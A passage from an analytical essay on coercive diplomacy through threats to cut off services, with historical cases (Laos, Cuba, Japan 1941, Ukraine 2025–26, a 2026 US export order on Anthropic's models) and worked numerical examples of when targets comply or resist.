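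In some disputes, the nature of the conflict fixes how much each side cares. In others, George and Simons argue, the coercer can shift the balance of motivation by demanding only what its own vital interests require, leaving the target's vital interests alone, and by offering an inducement that weakens the target's motivation to resist. Kennedy did both in Laos and in Cuba. In the missile crisis, he asked Khrushchev to remove the missiles but did not insist that Castro be removed or that Soviet influence on the island end.

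Laos in 1961 and Vietnam in 1965 make a useful comparison because the United States was trying to influence North Vietnam in both cases. In Laos, Kennedy reduced the American aim from an anti-communist government to a neutral one. He also offered to withdraw the American military mission and send all aid through an international body if the communist governments did the same. Ho Chi Minh could accept these terms because they preserved his position for pursuing the goal he cared about most, which was in South Vietnam.

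Four years later President Johnson asked Ho to give up that goal itself, when Hanoi believed it was close to unifying the country. In a speech at Johns Hopkins University in April 1965, Johnson added an inducement, development aid for the region, and said privately that Ho could not resist it. George and Simons doubt that anyone in Hanoi would have seen it as more than a public bribe for abandoning the Viet Cong. The offer might have settled a dispute over something less important, but it did not reduce Hanoi's motivation to unite Vietnam.

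The two crises differed in more than the size of the demand. The Soviet Union wanted a compromise in Laos and pressed its allies to accept one, whereas by 1965 China had the most influence in Hanoi and was encouraging it to hold out. Johnson also set no deadline. Even so, the United States was now demanding that Hanoi give up a goal it had fought for since the 1950s, rather than one it could postpone, and this very likely mattered a great deal.

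A coercer that lowers its demand may seem not to care very much. When Kennedy first signaled that he would settle for a neutral Laos, the communist governments rejected the American proposal and their allies in Laos began a major offensive. He then had to add threats of intervention and a larger military commitment. George and Simons wonder whether this experience influenced his handling of the missile crisis, when he refused to discuss concessions until he had convinced Khrushchev of his resolve.

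### Why weak targets resist strong coercers

A strong coercer seems well placed to create the asymmetry, since it can afford to ask for little and pay generously. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers an explanation of why strong coercers nevertheless fail so often. States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, and many of those opponents refuse. The argument runs as follows:

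1. A target that gives in to an aggressor loses what the aggressor demanded and also damages its reputation, which may invite further demands.
2. The coercer has an incentive to anticipate this reputational cost and can offset it by making a side payment or a smaller demand. If it does so, even a target that worries about its reputation will comply.
3. The coercer does not know how large the reputational cost is, and military strength makes it more likely to underestimate it.
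4. Strong coercers therefore tend to compensate their targets too little, and the targets refuse.

The argument depends most on the third premise, because without it a strong coercer would simply pay enough. That premise is also the hardest to check, since historians can rarely measure how much a government valued its reputation.

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that strong coercers misjudge their targets. In this model the coercer makes a single demand, and if the target refuses, the two fight a war and the winner takes everything in dispute. The target may be "tough", meaning war would cost it relatively little, or "weak", and the coercer knows only how likely each is. A target will concede up to what it expects to lose by fighting, including the cost of the war itself.

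Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disputed territory is worth 100 and that the coercer would win a war 30 percent of the time, at a cost to itself of 20. War would cost a tough target 10 and a weak one 20, so the tough target will concede up to 40 rather than fight, and the weak one up to 50. If the coercer demands 50 and the target turns out to be tough, the coercer fights and can expect 30 − 20 = 10. Demanding 50 is better if the chance of a tough target is below 25 percent. Otherwise the coercer should demand 40, which either target would concede.

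Now suppose the coercer becomes stronger, so that it would win half the time at a cost of 10, while war would cost the two types of target 20 and 40. The safe demand rises to 70 and the risky one to 90. The coercer now chooses the risky demand if the chance of a tough target is below 40 percent. Its threats fail more often because it loses less when they fail and gains more when they succeed.

The prospect of another dispute makes weak targets harder to coerce. A weak target that concedes now reveals that it is weak and will face the larger demand next time. It can do better by refusing a demand it would otherwise accept, so that the coercer thinks it is tough. If both sides value the next dispute half as much as the present one, the weak target in the first example will concede only 45 instead of 50.

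Sechser uses the Soviet threats against Finland in 1939 as an example in both works. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and demanded a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, anchorage rights and a number of islands. The Finns refused, and he attacked on 30 November. Finland sued for peace after more than three months and gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Stalin had expected an easy victory, which fits the theory that strong coercers take bigger risks. But the Finns had good reason to fear what a Soviet base on their coast would lead to, so the case does not show that they refused in order to protect their reputation.

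Sechser leaves open whether the model applies to nonmilitary coercion. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* makes a related argument about sanctions. A government that expects frequent disputes with a target is more willing to use economic pressure, even at considerable cost to itself, but the target will concede less if it expects them too. An operator that has had disputes with a government every year should therefore expect more resistance than one making its first demand.

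Not everyone accepts that giving in is so damaging to a target. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that the usual presumption against appeasement is far too strong. Sechser's later model also allows for harmless concessions. If the coercer demands so little that tough and weak targets alike would accept, complying does not reveal which type the target is. A small demand is therefore easier to meet, both because the target gives up little and because complying does not mark it as weak.

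### Demands that threaten survival

Haun explains weak states' resistance by what the coercer demands. A great power's military advantage tempts it to make large demands, which may threaten the survival of the target state, its regime or its leader. A target that believes any of these is at risk will probably resist for as long as it has the means. Yet in 116 crises between great powers and weak states from 1918 to 2003, coercion succeeded just over half the time.

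The distinction between state, regime and leader matters because accepting a demand that does a country no harm can still bring down its regime or leader. Haun points out that conceding even a minor point may make a government look weak to opponents planning a revolt. Including this danger makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because almost any concession carries some political risk that a scholar can cite after a leader refuses. The explanation is most convincing when the demand itself would remove someone from power.

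Haun also doubts that fear of new demands explains most refusals, because great powers have found ways to reassure weaker opponents, such as bringing other great powers into the negotiations or exchanging small concessions step by step. Sechser also expects targets to comply when the coercer compensates them adequately, so this objection challenges his argument less than it may seem to.

### What dependence does not change

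A threat to cut off a service is stronger when the target depends on that service, because the target would lose more, but dependence does not make the target value what the coercer demands any less. De Gaulle's army in 1945 and Japan in 1941 both relied on American supplies, but the French had only to leave a small Italian valley, whereas Japan would have had to leave China and abandon its hopes of dominating the region. George and Simons consider the extreme size of that demand the critical variable in Japan's refusal.

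In the running example, the government returned the data center because complying meant a loss of 42 but avoided an expected loss of 50. Suppose the operator demands something worth twice as much to the government, so that D rises from 30 to 60. The left side of the inequality is now 60 + 12 = 72, the right side is still 50, and the government resists. To change its mind, the operator would need a cutoff that did more than 144 units of damage instead of 100, an inducement worth more than 22, or a chance of carrying out the threat above 82 percent. Removing all doubt about the operator's good faith would only make the two sides equal, at 60 each.

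A demand for control is especially likely to fail. A government that gave the operator a seat in the cabinet, or authority over the central bank, would be less able to refuse later demands. Its leaders may also lose their positions, which is the kind of loss Haun expects targets to resist most. A demand to pay an overdue invoice, return seized equipment or stop copying the operator's software has neither effect.

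A threat can itself increase the target's motivation to resist. *Coercion and Provocation* reviews cases in which threats and force seem to have strengthened the target's resolve, and proposes that concern for reputation and honor is the reason. A minister who would have returned the data center after a private complaint may feel unable to do so once the operator has threatened the country's pensions. The threat has then raised D, even though the operator's demand is unchanged.

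A patient coercer could, however, divide a large demand into small ones and obtain each in turn. Hitler's successive demands in the 1930s suggest that this can work for a time. In the table, the operator wants concessions worth 60 and asks for 30 at a time. All other values stay at the baseline.

| Demand on the government | Cost of complying | Expected loss avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
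| 60 at once | 60 + 12 = 72 | 50 | Resists |
| First 30, with the usual doubts about what will follow | 30 + 12 = 42 | 50 | Yields |
| First 30, when it is certain that the other 30 will follow | 30 + 30 = 60 | 50 | Resists |
| Second 30, when the chance of further demands has risen to 0.6 | 30 + 24 = 54 | 50 | Resists |
| Second 30, when a backup system has cut the loss to 80 | 30 + 12 = 42 | 40 | Resists |

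Dividing the demand works only while the target does not foresee the later demands. A government that foresees them should count them as part of what it would give up by accepting the first, and one that does not will become suspicious when the second arrives. In 1939, when Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and kept asking whether Finland might give up this island, the Finns realized that the negotiators were testing Finland's resolve and refused to go along.

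A threat to stop a service also weakens over a long series of demands, because the target has time to build a replacement. A military threat does not weaken in this way, although the target may use the delay to find allies or arm itself.

The objection is stronger when an early concession weakens the target's ability to resist. Czechoslovakia surrendered the border region containing its main fortifications in 1938, and Germany took Prague within six months. An operator could similarly start by asking the government to close a rival payment network, which might do little harm at the time but would make the next cutoff far more damaging. A target should therefore judge a small demand partly by how it would change L. If the target is paying attention, an operator will find it hard to build a large gain from demands that don't affect L.

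### American pressure on Ukraine, 2025–26

Since March 2025 the United States has repeatedly used Ukraine's dependence on American weapons and intelligence to press for concessions, and its demands have changed considerably. The first episode followed a public argument between President Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy at the White House on 28 February, which left a planned agreement on Ukrainian minerals unsigned. On 3 March Trump suspended military aid, including weapons already on their way. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing.

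The pause extended to a largely automated service. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to imagery they received through an American government program. The government was able to do this without shutting down the satellites or cutting off other customers.

Washington wanted Ukraine to show that it was committed to negotiating peace, a vague demand that did not require much sacrifice. Zelenskyy responded on 4 March, before officials had confirmed the intelligence pause. He called the argument at the White House regrettable, said Ukraine was ready to sign the minerals agreement, and proposed a truce in the air and at sea if Russia would do the same. At talks in Jeddah on 11 March, eight days after the first suspension, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a general 30-day cease-fire, on condition that Russia accepted it too. The two governments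 announced in a joint statement that the United States would immediately end the intelligence pause and resume military aid.

Ukraine plainly cared more about the war than the United States did, but it had little at stake in this demand. It gave up no territory by accepting a cease-fire that depended on Russia's consent, and if Moscow refused, Trump might turn his pressure on Russia instead. Russia did not accept the general cease-fire, so Ukraine regained its aid and intelligence without having to carry out its main promise.

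Kyiv's decision may have other explanations. Britain and France had already been promoting a limited truce and urging Zelenskyy to repair relations with Trump, so Ukraine might have made a similar offer without any cutoff. Its forces were also losing ground in Russia's Kursk region, which made a pause in the fighting more attractive, although the loss of American intelligence may have contributed to those setbacks. The best evidence that the pressure mattered is that Ukraine accepted an agreement in Jeddah without security guarantees. Zelenskyy had argued at the White House that a cease-fire without them would not hold. The cutoff probably led Kyiv to accept a tolerable agreement sooner, and on weaker terms, than it otherwise would have.

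Ukraine resisted more when the United States made a much larger demand in November 2025. The Trump administration presented a 28-point peace plan under which Ukraine would withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, limit the size of its army and renounce NATO membership. Reuters reported on 21 November that the United States had threatened to cut intelligence and weapons supplies to make Ukraine accept the plan within a week. Zelenskyy told Ukrainians that they might have to choose between losing their dignity and losing a key partner. American and Ukrainian negotiators revised the plan in Geneva two days later. The deadline passed without a cutoff, and at the end of the year Ukraine had still not agreed to withdraw.

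The size of the demand is a natural explanation for the difference, but other things had changed too. In March the United States had stopped its aid, whereas in November it only threatened to, and Kyiv may have doubted that it would follow through. European governments had also begun to buy American weapons for Ukraine, which gave Washington less direct control over the supply and a commercial reason to continue it. In the notation, D was much higher in November, but p and L may have been lower.

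In October 2026 Washington again threatened to halt intelligence sharing with Ukraine, this time to stop Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. warned Ukraine on intelligence sharing over refinery strikes at Miami talks* (2026) cites an Axios report that the envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner delivered the threat during talks in Miami. Zelenskyy confirmed the threat on 13 October and said the United States had not yet acted on it, according to the same outlet's *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing* (2026).

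Giving up the refinery attacks would hurt Ukraine less than surrendering territory, but more than accepting a cease-fire that Russia was likely to reject, because the attacks are one of its few ways of damaging the Russian war economy. The United States had also threatened to suspend European purchases of American weapons for Kyiv, according to a CNN report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). Suspending these purchases would increase Ukraine's loss from a cutoff by closing off one of the ways it had found to replace American aid, but Ukraine would still have to give up the same attacks to avoid the cutoff.

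## Clear demands and clear terms of settlement

A target may understand exactly what a coercer wants and still not know what will happen if it agrees. George and Simons therefore distinguish clarity of objective, which concerns the demand, from clarity of terms, which concerns how the dispute ends. Clear terms specify what each side will do, in what order, and how each can check that the other has done it.

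While pressuring Japan in 1941, the United States made clear that it wanted Japan out of China, but it offered Japan's leaders no specific arrangement that would restore their oil. In late November the Roosevelt administration considered offering a temporary settlement, then decided to restate its "fundamental principles of peace" instead. George and Simons wonder how Japan's civilian leaders would have responded to the more specific offer, though they note that Britain and China would have strongly opposed it.

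### Vietnam, Nicaragua and Laos

A clear objective helps the coercer choose among measures, and a consistent demand helps persuade the target that the coercer is serious. In Vietnam in early 1965, the Johnson administration used the same actions to send messages to several audiences, and its other objectives kept obscuring what it wanted Hanoi to do.

President Reagan never settled a dispute among his officials over the purpose of the pressure on Nicaragua. Some American aims concerned regional security, while others required the Sandinista government to fall. A Sandinista leader willing to change the country's foreign policy could not know whether that would be enough to end the pressure. George and Simons think that suitable assurances in 1984 might have produced an agreement that met most of Washington's regional security aims, but not the collapse of Sandinista rule that the administration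 hoped for.

Laos is their main example of terms agreed in advance. Kennedy accepted some of the practical features of a neutral Laos before any formal settlement. He later agreed to join an international conference to work out the rest, provided a cease-fire took effect first. This order protected both sides. The United States did not have to negotiate while its allies in Laos were losing ground, and the communist governments knew what the conference would be about before they stopped fighting. A cease-fire is also fairly easy to verify, because both sides can see whether the shooting has stopped.

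Precise terms do not help when the demand is extreme. If the terms threaten the target more than the punishment does, spelling them out only confirms that it should refuse. A clear demand can also fail for other reasons, as it did against Iraq in 1990–91. In a chapter of the Stimson Center's *China's Use of Armed Coercion* (2023), Junyang Hu and James Siebens argue that China clearly communicated its threats before fighting in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and against Vietnam in 1979, and carried them out when the other side did not meet its demands. They chose three cases that ended in war, so the chapter cannot show how often clear threats work, but it does show that clarity is not sufficient.

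### Specific demands and the case for vagueness

The best statistical evidence on this condition comes from the Stimson Center's study of American military coercion, in which the United States failed about as often as it succeeded. Melanie Sisson and Barry Blechman, who co-wrote the study, explained its design at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *How the United States Can Use Force Short of War* (2020). The data cover 14 target countries from January 1991 to June 2018 and include 21 instances in which the United States used limited force to influence a decision. They exclude the war on terror and operations such as Desert Storm that imposed an outcome instead of giving the target a choice.

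The researchers sorted American demands into eight specific kinds, such as not harming civilians or not acquiring certain weapons. They counted a success if the target complied, whether or not the United States achieved a larger goal such as democracy in Haiti. Specific demands made compliance more likely, and vague public threats made it less likely. The Stimson Center suggests two reasons. A target may misunderstand an unclear demand and defy it by accident, or it may conclude that American policy is not yet fixed and that resistance could change it. Better wording would prevent the misunderstanding, but Washington would have to decide more firmly on its policy to convince a target that resistance won't change it.

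Success also depended heavily on what the United States demanded. The event's moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, quoted success rates of 92 percent for protecting the territory of allies and 17 percent for changing regimes. The first figure may partly reflect easier cases, since a target can satisfy a demand to leave an ally's territory alone by doing nothing.

Sisson describes the results as causal because the statistical model separates the effect of each factor from the others. That claim is too strong, because governments chose which crises to enter. A government that knows exactly what it wants is probably also more determined and better organized, and a model can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. The study also relied on leaders' stated aims and on open sources, so the researchers could have recorded a demand as unspecific when diplomats had spelled it out in private.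 Still, the finding agrees with the case studies, and both proposed explanations are plausible.

A coercer also has reasons to be vague. Allies who disagree about the final aim may be able to support a loosely worded demand. A coercer that has not committed to exact terms can accept a partial concession without seeming to retreat. The target may find it easier to yield if it can choose the form of its concession and present it as its own idea.

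When the United States put pressure on Ukraine in March 2025, its demand was vague enough for Zelenskyy to answer with his own truce proposal, but the joint statement that ended the cutoff set out precisely what Ukraine accepted and what the United States would restore. A vague demand followed by precise terms worked in this case because the two sides were talking constantly and the United States was willing to accept a reasonable offer.

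Vagueness is more useful in deterrence than in coercive diplomacy. If an operator announces exactly which violations will lead it to cut off a customer's service, the customer learns how much it can get away with, whereas a customer that is unsure of the limit may stay well away from it. In coercive diplomacy, the target has to act to end the pressure, so it needs to know which action will do so.

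### Telling a threat from a fault

Before a cutoff can persuade the target to do something, the target has to learn that the interruption is deliberate, who is responsible for it, and what would end it. A government knows that the bombing of its airfields is deliberate, but when its payment system stops, it may not know whether anyone intended that.

Ordinary failures can be as disruptive as a deliberate cutoff. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, separate outages in the United States hit air traffic control, Microsoft's email and office software, banks and the National Security Agency. The Federal Aviation Administration counted 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November, and Microsoft said its main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). The nationwide halt to flights was the longest since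 the attacks of September 2001.

Officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. But Senators Josh Hawley and Jack Reed said the pattern needed more explanation, according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026). The Straits Times also raised the possibility that layoffs and pressure from AI had made systems less resilient. On 18 November the administration was still trying to calm fears of an attack, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

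A target may therefore dismiss a deliberate interruption as a fault, or mistake an accident for a threat. Sisson describes military coercion as an attempt to distinguish a signal from noise, and finds that moving forces into a region is more effective than already having them there. Blechman's explanation is that a permanent presence is part of the background, whereas a new deployment gets the opponent's attention. For automated services, the background includes unintended outages.

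An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the operator in the running example might stop payments for a few hours to show what it can do. The government puts the chance of this at 30 percent on a day the operator has named in advance, and at 1 percent on any given day if it has named none. Faults of the same length occur on 2 percent of days in normal times and 20 percent of days in a bad month.

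| Has the operator named the day? | Chance of a fault that day | Chance that an interruption is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 96% |
| Yes | 20% | 68% |
| No | 2% | 34% |
| No | 20% | 5% |

The third column is the chance of a deliberate interruption divided by the chance of any interruption. In the first row, this is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02), or about 0.96. In the last row, the government would be right to treat an interruption as a technical fault rather than a threat.

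A coercer may prefer to interrupt a service without announcement so that it can deny responsibility and avoid retaliation or a lawsuit. But if it does deny responsibility, the target cannot connect the loss with the demand. An impostor could also claim responsibility for the outage and attach a demand to it. The target can test such a claim by asking the claimant to do something that only the party in control could, such as say when the service will return.

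Even when an interruption is plainly deliberate, it may be hard to tell who decided on it. George and Simons write that President Roosevelt had not clearly chosen a complete oil embargo against Japan in 1941. Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused Japan's applications for petroleum licenses, contrary to a decision that Roosevelt had communicated only loosely, and Roosevelt let the result stand. Japan's leaders were responding to a much harsher policy than the president had intended. Automated services make such confusion more likely, because a fraud filter or compliance rule can suspend a customer before anyone has considered the case.

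A dispute over email at the International Criminal Court in The Hague also left it unclear whose decision would have reversed a loss of service. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but confirmed that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be accurate if one official lost access and the institution did not. It is unclear how far Microsoft, the court or the sanctions themselves determined the result.

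### What would count as compliance

Suppose that in the running example the government knows the threat is real and who is making it, but the operator has demanded only that it "respect the company's property". This might mean returning the building, returning the servers, deleting copies of the software, or giving back engineers' notes that the police took. The government could hand back the data center in good faith and still lose its payment system because the operator expected more.

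This uncertainty raises r, the chance of a cutoff after compliance. The baseline r of 0.1 reflected the government's fear that the operator would act in bad faith. A further 0.25 chance that the two sides will disagree about whether the government has complied raises r to 0.35. The left side of the compliance inequality is still 42, but the right side falls from 50 to (0.6 − 0.35) × 100 = 25, so the government resists.

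With r at 0.35, instead of strengthening its threat, the operator would do better to provide a list of what it wants back, a date, and an inspector whom both sides accept. These can bring r back to 0.1 without changing the demand or making the cutoff worse. For a stronger threat to work, the loss from a cutoff would have to exceed 168 instead of 84, or the chance of a cutoff after defiance would have to rise above 0.77.

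The government could also try to remove the doubt itself by giving up everything the operator might have meant. If this larger concession meant a loss of 45 instead of 30 and brought r back to 0.1, complying would mean a total loss of 45 + 12 = 57. The expected loss from resisting is 50, so the government would still resist. An unclear demand can therefore fail whether the target reads it narrowly or broadly.

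Clear terms prevent only honest disagreements about the settlement. Stopping an operator from breaking its word or returning later with new demands requires credible assurances.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is highly capable at finding software flaws. Anthropic built Fable 5 on Mythos, with safeguards to block its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic argued that the order's scope left it no choice but to disable both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

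American customers thus also lost access, although the government had not told Anthropic to cut them off. In March 2025, by contrast, the government ended Ukrainian users' access to Maxar's satellite imagery without affecting other customers.

It is hard to say whether the order was coercion. The case that it was coercion of Anthropic rests on what officials said around it. The government had learned of a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report of tense calls between the company and senior officials before the order. One official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the issue should be easy to resolve and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". On this reading, the order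 resembled the landlord turning off the water in Schelling's example. It imposed a continuing loss on Anthropic until the company did what the government wanted, which was presumably to fix the weakness or cooperate more closely.

But Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company called the order a misunderstanding and sent technical staff to Washington to resolve it. It also argued that the technique was narrow and that other companies' models, which the government had not restricted, could produce similar results. Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic in a continuing quarrel over the military use of its models, while others thought it was preventing what it saw as a danger. If the purpose was punishment, the order was a reprisal, and if it was only to keep foreigners away from the models, Anthropic's later behavior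 was irrelevant. George acknowledged that historians have trouble distinguishing a reprisal from coercion when the government does not explain which it intends, and Anthropic faced a similar difficulty at the time.

Semafor's *US ends ban on exports of Anthropic’s advanced AI* (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had lifted the ban by the end of June. The quick reversal does not show that coercion worked, because the government may have changed its mind rather than obtained what it wanted from Anthropic. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked it to lift the restrictions, which they said kept the best models from people who defend computer systems.

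The order made no demand on allied governments, so it was not coercion toward them. Britain and France could do nothing to regain access except wait or complain. Yet many of their politicians reacted as if they had been threatened. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, pointed out that British hospitals had been trying out the model when a foreign government switched it off. In the European Parliament, Christophe Grudler said that the United States had a real "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it.

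The order strengthened existing plans for independence. The European Commission had proposed its package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, and Canada had published an AI strategy with a similar aim the week before the order. Afterward, European lawmakers called more urgently for independence from American technology, and technology executives in Asia used the disruption to promote their own products. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advised companies to start planning for the possible loss of AI models they rely on. These reactions are better evidence of changed priorities than of reduced dependence, which would take much longer to appear.

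Secretary of State Rubio then tried to limit the damage. In a cable of 16 July, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, he told diplomats around the world how to answer the "kill switch" charge. They were to say that the government had no "magic button", and that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or testing a powerful model for 30 days before its release, was not a kill switch. They were also to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures and call building rival AI systems from the ground up a waste of time and resources.

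Rubio had a point about the button, since Anthropic had turned off the models itself. But it would make little difference to a hospital that lost access whether the company or the government had cut it off. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June order, and allies could not learn from a general denial when the United States would restrict their access again or what they could do to prevent it. Matthew Ferren had argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the administration needed a coherent strategy to keep allies' support and their trust in American AI.

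The episode could make a future American threat to allies either stronger or weaker. Allies now have more reason to believe that Washington will carry out a cutoff, which raises p. But they have also seen that they can lose a service without having defied anyone, which raises r. Any substitutes they develop will lower L. Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, r rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and L falls from 100 to 90. The right side of the compliance inequality is then (0.7 − 0.25) × 90 = 40.5, just below the 42 that the target would lose by complying. A target that would have yielded before the cutoff would now resist, even though it was surer that the threat was real.

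## A sense of urgency

A target feels a sense of urgency when it believes that delay will harm it. A deadline can create this belief, but a target can also ignore a deadline or feel great urgency without one. George and Simons find it unclear, for instance, whether Saddam Hussein ever saw the January 1991 deadline as urgent. The ultimatum did not specify when the coalition would attack, so at first the date marked only the start of a period in which war might come. In the Laos crisis, Kennedy conveyed urgency largely through coordinated talks with Indian, British and Soviet leaders and meetings of the regional alliance.

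Urgency also differs from the size of the threatened loss. If an operator threatens to end a government's payment service in five years, the government has good reason to worry but little reason to answer this week. It may reply faster to a smaller loss that grows every day.

### Ultimata and their risks

George and Simons tie urgency to ultimatums by definition, but offer no evidence that targets under milder pressure feel no urgency. If urgency is a belief, slow sanctions can create it once the target's stocks run low, whatever the coercer intended. They call the oil embargo on Japan the equivalent of a tacit ultimatum, even though Washington set no deadline. That comes close to defining an ultimatum as any pressure that creates urgency.

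The cases of Libya and Nicaragua give some reason to doubt that success requires an ultimatum. Milder pressure had some success in both, but the outcomes were too unclear to settle the matter. Laos and Cuba cannot settle it either, because Kennedy did not rely on an ultimatum alone.

George and Simons say an ultimatum carries four risks. The target may think the threat is a bluff, and the coercer must then decide whether to carry it out. The target may refuse because giving in would be humiliating. It may believe the threat and start a war rather than comply. Or it may accept the demand partly or ambiguously, hoping the coercer will settle for less.

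The Bush administration worried a good deal that Iraq would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal. Well-informed journalists called this the administration's "nightmare scenario", and officials made detailed plans for it. Partial acceptance may be even more useful to the target of a service-denial threat, because it gives the target time to build a replacement. A government could, for example, return the operator's building but keep the servers and offer to discuss them.

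Sweijs disputes the assumption that ultimata are necessarily risky. In most of the study's episodes that escalated, the coercers achieved their demands. This is more reassuring for a government willing to fight than for one that chose coercive diplomacy to avoid fighting. Sweijs also sorts ultimata into dictates, conditional declarations of war, bluffs and brinkmanship. These types differ so much that an average success rate may be a poor guide to any one of them.

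A coercer can also create too much urgency. During the missile crisis, Kennedy slowed events to give diplomacy time to work. A target needs time to comply as well as to decide. If a government needs two weeks to hand back a data center and the operator allows two days, the government may lose the service even though it has agreed to the demand. In the compliance inequality, too short a deadline raises r, the chance of a cutoff after compliance, which weakens the threat.

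### Reserves and substitution time

An operator can choose when a service stops, but not how soon the target will find the loss intolerable. That depends mostly on the target's reserves and how long it would need to replace the service. A distinction drawn by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye helps to explain why. Sensitivity is the loss a country suffers at once, before it has changed its policies, while vulnerability is the loss that remains after it has adjusted. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to an embargo, but the one that can switch cheaply to its own coal is less vulnerable.

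In the running example, the loss from a cutoff, L, was 100. Suppose the government loses 5 a day for the 20 days it needs to find a substitute. This daily loss measures its sensitivity, while its vulnerability depends on how well it can adjust. Now suppose it has 15 days of reserves, held as banknotes in bank vaults. It would then suffer the loss on only five days, so L falls to 25. The right side of the compliance inequality becomes (0.6 − 0.1) × 25 = 12.5. The government would still lose 42 by complying, so it resists.

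Much smaller reserves would also be enough. With the other values unchanged, the government yields only if L is above 84, and 3.2 days of reserves would reduce L to 84. The table compares reserves with other ways of adjusting.

| Government's position | L | Expected loss avoided by complying | Decision, when complying costs 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserves, 20 days to find a substitute | 5 × 20 = 100 | 50 | Yields |
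| 15 days of reserves, 20 days to find a substitute | 5 × 5 = 25 | 12.5 | Resists |
| No reserves, but staff can process half of all payments by hand | 2.5 × 20 = 50 | 25 | Resists |
| No reserves, but a second supplier can take over after 5 days | 5 × 5 = 25 | 12.5 | Resists |
| 15 days of reserves, 40 days to find a substitute | 5 × 25 = 125 | 62.5 | Yields |

The government in the last row faces the largest loss in the table but feels little urgency at first. If the operator carries out the threat, the government can live on its reserves for 15 days, see whether the operator relents, and give in only when the banknotes run out. It loses nothing by waiting if the operator keeps the offer open and can restore the service quickly. A government without reserves, by contrast, loses 5 each day it waits. An operator that knows only how much a long cutoff would hurt may therefore expect an answer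 much too soon.

Cutting off a highly automated service often leaves the target little time. Some of these services provide something that nobody can store. A power grid has to match supply and demand from one second to the next, so a utility cannot stockpile dispatch decisions. Companies also automate logistics partly to hold less stock, so shelves may be empty within days if the ordering system stops. Automation can also remove the fallback, because the clerks who knew the manual procedure retire and nobody trains new ones. But the target has plenty of time with some automated services. Software installed on the target's own machines may run for months before it needs an update or a new license.

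A target can hold out longer by keeping stocks, maintaining a manual procedure or paying a second supplier. But stocks tie up money, people forget a manual procedure unless they practice it, and a second supplier is of little help if it relies on the same infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that when essential institutions share AI models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. It also argues that people do not lose control merely by delegating decisions to AI, since they may still be able to replace the system or revise the arrangement. The same holds for a government that depends on an operator, though its power to replace the system helps much less if replacement would take a year and its reserves would last a week.

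### The oil embargo on Japan

The American embargo on Japan in 1941 is the best available test of whether a cutoff creates urgency, because Japan had a limited stock of oil and few ways to replace it, and its leaders left unusually good records of their discussions. The United States supplied more than 70 percent of Japan's oil imports in 1938, judging by estimates in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of the embargo's origins.

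Japan had seen the danger and was building oil reserves. Between 1939 and February 1941 it used special purchasing arrangements to import an extra 1.37 million kiloliters, about a quarter of a normal year's imports. In the spring of 1941, American officials estimated that Japan had enough oil for about two years of war. They also predicted that if the United States and its allies stopped all supplies, Japan's only option would be to seize the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), which had large oil fields.

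In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, from which they could threaten those fields. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Roosevelt thought of the freeze as a noose around Japan's neck that he could "jerk now and then", and expected some oil to keep flowing. Rules issued on 1 August banned exports of aviation fuel but allowed Japan to buy other oil products up to prewar levels.

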